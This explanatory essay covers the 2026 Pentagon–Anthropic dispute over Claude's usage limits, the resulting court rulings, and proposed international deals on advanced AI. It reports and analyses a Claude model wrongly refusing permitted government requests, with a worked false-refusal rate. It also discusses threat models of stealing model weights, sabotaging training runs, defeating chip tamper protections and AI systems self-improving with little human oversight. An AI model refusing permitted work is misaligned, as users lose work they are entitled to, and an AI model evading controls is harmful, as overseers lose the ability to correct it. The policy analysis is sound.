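Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also cleared the company for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

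The usage policy for the military was looser than the one for commercial customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block anything. The company later told an appeals court that it had no way to stop the military from using a deployed model, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

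In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, while they were still negotiating, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general policy, and other suppliers could have asked for the same.

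Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei replied publicly on the 26th that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two laws.

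### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them ahead of its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, so the president cannot use the act to take over a company.

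A demand for more of what Anthropic already sold would have had a strong legal basis. The government could probably have required the company to keep supplying Claude Gov and to serve the military before its commercial customers.

It is less clear whether the government could have demanded the same model without the two limits. Anthropic wouldn't have had to build anything new, because the limits were only contract terms. But a court would have had to decide whether the power to make a company accept a contract includes the power to write the terms. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its limits were such terms, since they had been in every military usage policy. The government could have replied that the phrase covers things like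 price and delivery, and that a regulation can't narrow a power that Congress gave the president.

Retraining would have been the hardest thing to compel. If training had taught Claude to refuse a task, deleting a contract clause wouldn't have made it comply. Anthropic would have had to train a different model, and the same regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. The company could also have argued that choosing what its model will and won't say is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government compulsion. It is uncertain how courts would treat that argument.

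Even a valid order would have been hard to enforce. The government can make a company deliver a model, but it can't easily tell whether reluctant researchers have done their best work on it. An occupier of TSMC's factories would have similar trouble with the engineers there, although wafers are much easier to inspect than language models.

### Why Hegseth chose exclusion

Hegseth's announcement didn't mention the Defense Production Act or explain why he had dropped it. He may have done so because of the legal doubts. Using the act would have required him to claim that Claude was essential to national defence, but he then had to claim that Anthropic was a danger in order to exclude it. Lin later treated this switch as evidence that Hegseth didn't really fear sabotage.

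He also needed the act less than his threat implied. A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change or wear out, so the military could keep using the copies it had. These were highly valuable at first, but would become less so as newer models overtook them. Under Hegseth's order, Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. In the short run, the government could therefore expect most of what a priority order would have given it. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

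In the longer run, the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal within hours of the break. Hegseth therefore had a much better fallback than an invader of Taiwan would have.

Publicly punishing Anthropic by excluding it could also warn all the other companies, whereas a priority order would have affected only Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", and that it presumably meant to deter other AI companies and defence contractors. Kissinger had a similar reason for bombing Cambodia in 1975.

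Exclusion was a far more severe threat than cancelling the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. It still refused to give up the limits, and told the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. It may also have expected to win in court, or thought that it would lose staff and customers if it gave in.

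The assurance was weak as well. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. If she is right, punishment was about as likely after compliance as after refusal, and in Pauly's theory such a threat can't win any concession. But the government's lawyers devised their argument months after the deadline, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had agreed.

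### The argument over a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that it must be free to use any tool it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* puts it. Congress, the courts and an elected president already set limits on the armed forces, and Anthropic's terms would add limits written by people whom voters can't remove.

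Officials also gave practical reasons. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Commanders can't wait for an answer in the middle of a missile attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to that use, but a commander might still wonder whether it would object to the next one.

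Michael argued that the same problem would spread through the Pentagon's contractors. On CNBC in November 2026 he asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" If those companies can't use Claude for weapons work, he argued, depending on it puts the supply chain at risk. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits that Lin found were still in dispute.

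Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, and not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude made too many mistakes to be trusted to kill people unsupervised. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for AI. The government can lawfully collect or buy a great deal of information about Americans, and their privacy has depended partly on no agency having enough staff to go through it all. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

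The two sides disagree most deeply over whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to accept a limit that the Pentagon itself partly controlled. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that Congress should tighten the law if it is too loose, because a software contract is a poor substitute for legislation.

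The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but it doesn't justify forbidding a company that sells the army boots to use Claude for its accounts. In court, the government's lawyers conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose that part of the ban.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August 2026 Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim over the broad bans and the designation under section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces. Hegseth had made the other designation under section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one.

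| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether the law requires a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
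| Whether Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first | Yes | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Whether milder measures would have worked | No sign that Hegseth considered any | He could reasonably prefer a "clean break" |
| Result | Broad bans and designation struck down | Anthropic stays out of Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work |

Both courts can be right about the statutes. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted, according to a National Law Review summary, that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but he held that the 2018 law didn't require one.

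Their accounts of why the government acted are harder to reconcile, since they were judging the same officials over the same few days. Lin relied on what those officials had written. In his four-page memorandum, the government's whole written justification, Michael said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Katsas relied more on the fact that Amodei had called for limits on AI for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after he published his views.

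Each judge probably has part of the explanation. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, and Katsas ruled only on the narrower ban. The refusal doesn't explain why Trump also cut off agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Anger at the public criticism explains those steps better.

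Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile acts because it comes at the end of a list of them. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

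### When training counts as manipulation

The Pentagon first justified the ban by saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. That claim failed in Lin's court, where the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account that it had no access to deployed models. In Washington the majority relied on Anthropic's training of Claude, before deployment, to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

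This worry has some technical basis. A model trained to refuse one kind of request will sometimes refuse others that resemble it. If Claude wrongly refused one permitted request in 1,000, and a defence system sent it 500 requests during an attack, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be 39 percent. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic intending harm, and at the oral argument in May Katsas seemed less concerned with intentions than with results. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

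But the Pentagon can measure a fault like that. If it tried 10,000 permitted requests before installing the model, it should expect about ten refusals. Lin found that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies do test each version of Claude on realistic scenarios first, and that the government never explained why those tests weren't enough.

There was also little evidence of actual refusals. The majority said built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The known example is from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

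The ruling leaves an AI company with an awkward choice. If it puts a limit only in the contract, it can't enforce the limit on a classified network. If it trains the limit into the model, it works without supervision, but the government may treat the training as manipulation. In the earlier cases a technical defence made seizure less rewarding, whereas here the court accepted such a defence as a reason to punish the company.

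Every major AI model is trained to refuse something, so the majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The National Law Review suggests it could also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that can send out updates. A secretary would still have to find that the risk was significant and that milder measures weren't reasonably available. But the majority was so deferential on the second point that this requirement may not restrain a secretary much.

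### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). It also objects that the majority excused the missing procedure on the grounds that a hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

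In California, Lin made her temporary order permanent and denied the government even a short delay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government had appealed the temporary order in April, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the decision in Washington.

Anthropic has therefore won back the right to sell to civilian agencies and do ordinary business with defence contractors, but it remains shut out of the Pentagon's own work. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the likely damage as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. It nevertheless raised $81.3 billion when it listed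 its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a share listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The government still wants some of what Anthropic makes. In April the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and within days White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Mythos gave Anthropic its best leverage because the government couldn't get a similar model elsewhere, but Anthropic gained that leverage only after the ban.

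### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI published parts of its contract and revised them within days, after critics said the limits on surveillance were too weak. The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms in April 2026.

| Company | Uses it agreed to | Limits |
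| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the ban | Those in its military usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Neither use is intended without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto |
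| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

OpenAI's limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, and the company presented them as equally strong. But its limit on weapons applies only where existing rules require human control, so it would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its directive. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same even if the Pentagon changed its rules, which seems to be what Hegseth meant by a veto.

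OpenAI says its safeguards are better than contract language. Its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices, its own safety software checks how people use them, and staff with security clearances can watch for problems. If these safeguards work as described, OpenAI has more practical control over its model than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, but outsiders can't check which of them is right.

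Classified work makes any such limit hard to enforce. A company that can't see the prompts won't know about a breach unless someone inside the government tells it, and an employee with a clearance who sees a breach can't lawfully go to the press. The company could end its contract, but the Pentagon might then treat it as it treated Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI's safety software too, since software that blocks a lawful request changes how the product works just as training does. So OpenAI's limits will probably last only as long as the Pentagon has no strong reason to cross them.

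The threat to Anthropic probably did not produce these deals. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum, and OpenAI was already negotiating. The ban may have mattered more for later contracts, because any company that asked for stricter limits after February knew that Anthropic had been banned after doing so.

### Equity, revenue shares and a voluntary accord

Since 2025 the Trump administration has struck several other unusual deals with technology companies, usually by using its control over something the companies needed. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money Intel had already been awarded. Most of it was grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded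 that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Trump said afterwards that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job".

No law required Intel to sell, but refusing could have meant losing the grants and continuing a fight with the president. In return, the government paid out the money sooner and dropped its claim to a share of the profits from the subsidised projects. This was a mild form of deal under threat, because the threat was to withhold a benefit and keep attacking an executive, and nobody proposed to seize a factory.

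Nvidia's deal that month was closer to a toll. The government had barred the company from selling its H20 chip in China without a licence, then agreed to grant licences if Nvidia paid it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. AMD, a smaller rival, accepted the same terms. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make. Without a licence Nvidia earns nothing from Chinese buyers, so it would pay up to $50 for one. A charge of $15 leaves it a profit of $35. The government could refuse a licence, but its power to charge for one was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licences. Nvidia had little reason to sue, since the deal made it money.

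In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to the H200, a more powerful chip, with a 25 percent share. His administration then set up the share as a narrow tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which avoids calling it a charge on exports.

Some people have also discussed government stakes in AI laboratories. The Intel method would be harder to apply to them, because they raise most of their money from private investors and have no large federal grants to convert into shares. But they depend on the government for contracts, export rules and permits for data centres. A stake could create a conflict of interest, since the government would profit from the growth of companies whose safety it is supposed to oversee.

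On 29 September 2026, four days after the ruling in Washington, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

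No statute or stated penalty backed the accord, and some of the companies had their own reasons to sign. Amodei had been calling for outside checks on AI laboratories for weeks, and a promise of self-policing may help the industry delay stricter laws. But the companies also need the government's contracts, licences or goodwill. Anthropic, one of the six, was still under a Pentagon ban that it had been fighting in court since March.

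## Proposed deals between states over advanced AI

No state has publicly agreed to limit advanced AI because another threatened to seize or destroy it. Researchers have only proposed such deals and modelled when they might hold. The nearest thing to a real negotiation is an official dialogue that the United States and China opened in September 2026, mostly about how to warn each other of accidents.

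The proposals concern future superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. A country that built it well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way against all of them indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that this may be impossible, partly because the leader would have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation. But rivals who feared this outcome might still attack, even if they were mistaken. The leading country would then be the holder, and a rival able to wreck its project would be the stronger party, until the project succeeded and their positions reversed.

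### What a rival could take or destroy

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a disk the size of a pack of cards, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 27 minutes.

A state that hands over an AI model still has a copy, whereas Ukraine had one warhead fewer each time it sent one to Russia. A thief who returns a stolen model also still has a copy. Either could promise to delete its copies, but no inspector could prove that none was left. Bombing wouldn't reliably destroy a model either, because its owner can keep spare copies far from the data centre where it runs.

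A stolen model would also be worth much more than a captured chip factory. TSMC's machines would soon stop without parts from ASML, but a copied model needs only suitable chips and people who know how to run it. It loses value mainly as newer models surpass it.

| Target | What a seizure would yield | What destroying it would achieve | Could a deal remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A full working copy, while the owner keeps its own | Little, if the owner has backups | Not verifiably |
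| Chips | Computing power for any model | A delay until the owner replaces them | Yes, inspectors can count them |
| Data centres | Computing power, if the occupier can keep the site running | A delay, perhaps of a year or more | Yes, the owner can dismantle them |
| Staff | Know-how, if they cooperate | A delay while others learn the work | No, though they can stop working |

Most proposed deals focus on chips because chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

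### Keeping weights from a foreign state

A company can encrypt stored weights, but it also has to use them, often on thousands of chips that many employees and programs can reach. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They concluded that the fifth level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from government security agencies to reach it.

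States are harder to stop than criminals because they can recruit or coerce employees, interfere with equipment before it arrives, and keep trying for years. Companies can respond by giving fewer people and machines access to the model's weights and by limiting how fast data can leave the building. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, copying a 2-terabyte file of weights would take about 185 days, which would give the owner time to notice. Limiting the link speed wouldn't stop an insider from carrying out a disk.

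Better security could make sabotage more likely. A rival that expects to steal the leader's model has less reason to attack the data centre where the leader is training it. If the leader prevents theft, the rival loses that easy way of catching up and may see sabotage as its only option.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on that option. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it can succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

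They describe a series of possible attacks, each more severe than the last. A state would begin with espionage, then use insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage its rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies, first with cyberweapons and finally with missiles. The three think this threat already exists and want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals inspect some of their projects.

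Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading state gives up 30 to bid for dominance and gains 100 if it succeeds. The bid makes sense only if rivals have less than a 70 percent chance of stopping it. Suppose also that a rival would lose 80 if the bid succeeded, and that sabotage has a 70 percent chance of preventing this. Sabotage then saves the rival 56 on average, so the rival should go ahead unless it expects to lose more than that from the attack and any retaliation. If both states make this calculation, neither can expect to gain much from racing, and they may prefer a deal that limits them both.

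Critics doubt that the threat is clear enough to deter anyone. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI systems that take over AI research and improve themselves quickly with little human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that if this were the red line, rivals might not have time to detect the crossing and respond.

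Rivals may also fail to see the project. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, and a better training method might not be visible at all. Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem in a 2025 article in AI Frontiers. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

A third objection is that developers can spread their computing across many sites, much as Iran can spread out its cylinders of uranium. If an attack disabled six of ten sites and the other four carried on, a training run with a year to go would take two and a half years. The attacker would have delayed the run by eighteen months, might have started a war, and would then have to decide whether to attack again.

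Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that such large projects are hard to hide, since they need enormous facilities and many employees, and AI companies' security is poor. They also think deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, which governments can clarify by talking. They add that dispersal would not stop an insider from corrupting the training. Their broadest defence is that the alternatives are worse because, in a line that Patell and Guest quote, "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

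These replies are stronger evidence that a threat of sabotage exists than that it would be stable. If rivals can see projects today because companies leak, any serious effort to secure model weights will make those projects harder to see. The threat also gives a state very little assurance that it will be left alone if it complies. A rival with hidden access to its data centres could use that access whether or not the state crosses a red line, and ordinary commercial competition gives the rival a reason to do so.

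### Paying rivals to stop racing

A leader could instead offer its rivals a deal they would prefer to racing. Under the nuclear non-proliferation system, for example, states that renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections get help with civilian nuclear technology. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager named their 2022 working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, after this bargain. They use game theory to examine when the leader in a technology race would share knowledge with its rivals so that they drop out.

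A simpler example than theirs, again with invented numbers, shows the main conditions. Two states are racing for a prize worth 100. If there is no disaster, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and the follower 30 percent. In a disaster, neither gets the prize and each loses 100. Racing costs each state 10. Because both cut corners, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If the follower dropped out, the leader could take more care, and the chance would fall to 2 percent.

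| | Leader | Follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 0.9 × 70 − 10 − 10 = 43 | 0.9 × 30 − 10 − 10 = 7 |
| Follower stops, with no payment | 98 − 2 − 10 = 86 | −2 |

The follower would stop for a payment of at least 9, and the leader would pay up to 43, which leaves a wide range of possible deals. The range exists because racing is dangerous and wasteful. If the race carried no extra risk, a deal would save the two states only the follower's costs of 10.

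The deal also depends on what the leader shares. Medicines or finished services would benefit the follower without helping it race, but knowledge of how to build the models might do both. Suppose the shared knowledge would let the follower re-enter the race with an even chance of winning. Racing would then be worth 0.9 × 50 − 20, or 25, so the follower would need a payment of at least 27 to stay out, three times as much as before. The United States had the same concern in its deal with North Korea, so it offered a type of reactor less suited to making bomb material.

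The follower has to believe that the payments will continue after it stops developing advanced AI, when it has less to threaten the leader with. Sharing power rather than money might help, because a follower with a vote on what the leader builds or how it uses the system doesn't depend entirely on the leader's generosity.

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have suggested the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model for deals over advanced AI. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 under interim terms that gave the American member about 61 percent of the votes. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 percent. The United States gave up its majority even though it had the best technology. But much less was at stake than a decisive strategic advantage, and the American government could have launched its own satellites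 if the consortium had gone badly.

### A halt that other states would have to accept

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI. The group thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction.

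The central limit is on the computation used in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. It would find existing chips through company reports, intelligence, power consumption and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

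That limit fits the thresholds fairly well. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. But a hundred such groups, secretly linked and working together perfectly, could reach the upper threshold in two weeks, so the coalition would have to find nearly all the chips.

A fixed threshold also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or undermines monitoring. Scher and colleagues think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Coalition members would interview researchers and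 protect whistleblowers. These checks are much less reliable than counting chips, because a few people can develop a good idea without a large building.

Most countries would join the deal under threat. Signatories would get security and access to computing for permitted uses, while countries that refused would face export controls on chips. A state caught working towards superintelligence could face sanctions, visa bans and eventually measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project. That last step resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, except that the coalition would have agreed on a numerical red line beforehand.

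The threat would be much weaker against the coalition's own leaders. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply except the other, at the risk of war. Each would have to keep the agreement because it feared superintelligence, or feared that if it resumed development, the other would too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

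They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will doesn't exist and that progress in AI will make the plan less effective. Much depends on whether governments come to share their view of the danger. A state that expects to lose everything if anyone succeeds needs little threat to make it stop, while one that expects to win the race will need a large payment or a very credible threat.

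### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do alone if it were going to have superintelligence first. They propose that it try to show in advance that it wouldn't use the technology to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". The United States would be giving this assurance while rivals expected it to become overwhelmingly strong.

Adversaries may have two reasons to doubt a public promise by the United States. The first, the power shift problem, is that its behavior now may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power. Suppose that breaking the promise would do 50 units of damage to its reputation. That would deter it if it stood to gain only 40, but not if superintelligence raised the gain to 500. The second is that an aggressive government could make the promise and wait to break it. Foreign governments might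 have no later chance to punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A sincere president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. Pauly's theory mostly concerns what a threatener intends when it makes its demand, but in deals over advanced AI, rivals also have to guess the intentions of people who aren't yet in office.

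One kind of remedy gives a government more to lose by breaking its promise. The other, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, makes it difficult or impossible for a government to dominate its rivals, even if it wants to. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, changing war powers, and designing chips that wouldn't support AI with certain capabilities. They class other ideas, such as escrow arrangements, as speculative because these may depend on technology nobody has invented.

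They admit that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it, but a real rival would have doubts. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States gets it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States then tramples it, for an overall risk of 6 percent. If the rival rates the harm from a preventive war at 10 and the harm from being trampled at 200, war is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5 percent. Lowering the chance that the United States would use its advantage to trample the rival from 40 to 30 percent reduces the overall risk to 4.5 percent, and the rival no longer has reason to attack.

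A modest assurance can therefore prevent a war if the rival is near the threshold. Researchers disagree about how near governments are to it. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his co-authors are at one extreme, expecting preventive conflict to be likely, and other researchers at RAND are at the opposite extreme.

A promise by the American government may also have to cover American companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. They would probably not be reassured by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government demanded unrestricted lawful use of the company's model.

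### What a chip could check

Several of these deals would work better if chips could provide evidence of how they were used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip. This would let outsiders verify what the chip had done or would do. Under the MIRI proposal, for instance, the processor might confirm that a training run had stayed below 10²⁴ operations without revealing what the model was for. It could also enforce rules directly, by blocking forbidden work or stopping the chip when an operating licence expired.

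A secure enclosure would surround the device, which would disable itself if it detected tampering. Tamper evidence is a weaker protection. With it, inspectors can see that somebody has opened or disturbed a device, but not necessarily what they took or changed, and it is useless if inspectors can't get in.

Each state would also have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the device together and justify each choice, or each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie think a second processor might raise the added cost from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The enclosure would probably need a new joint design, because the science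 of physical protection is less mature than cryptography.

Inspectors would have to watch production too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent. With 100 it would be about 10 percent, and with a single device 0.1 percent. The number matters because secretly training a large model would require compromising many chips, while stealing a powerful model from inside the protected system might take only one.

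A state that physically possesses the chips and has plenty of time is the hardest opponent to defend against. It can use the best laboratories and specialists, has no police to fear, and can ruin chips while it learns. If each attempt on a device had only a 1 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success. After an open seizure, the state wouldn't have to hide the damage, so tamper evidence would give the victim no new information.

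Hardware guarantees are better at exposing cheating while a deal is in force than at protecting technology after it collapses. In 2002, for example, North Korea openly cut the IAEA's seals. Aarne and Petrie don't expect hardware guarantees to be enough alone, and would add chip registers, national intelligence agencies and the threat of retaliation.

If one government could withhold the licences, it could shut down another country's AI in a crisis, or threaten to do so. Joint control would reduce that danger, but it would also let any state with a veto block a necessary change to the rules.

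### Promising early, before anyone has won

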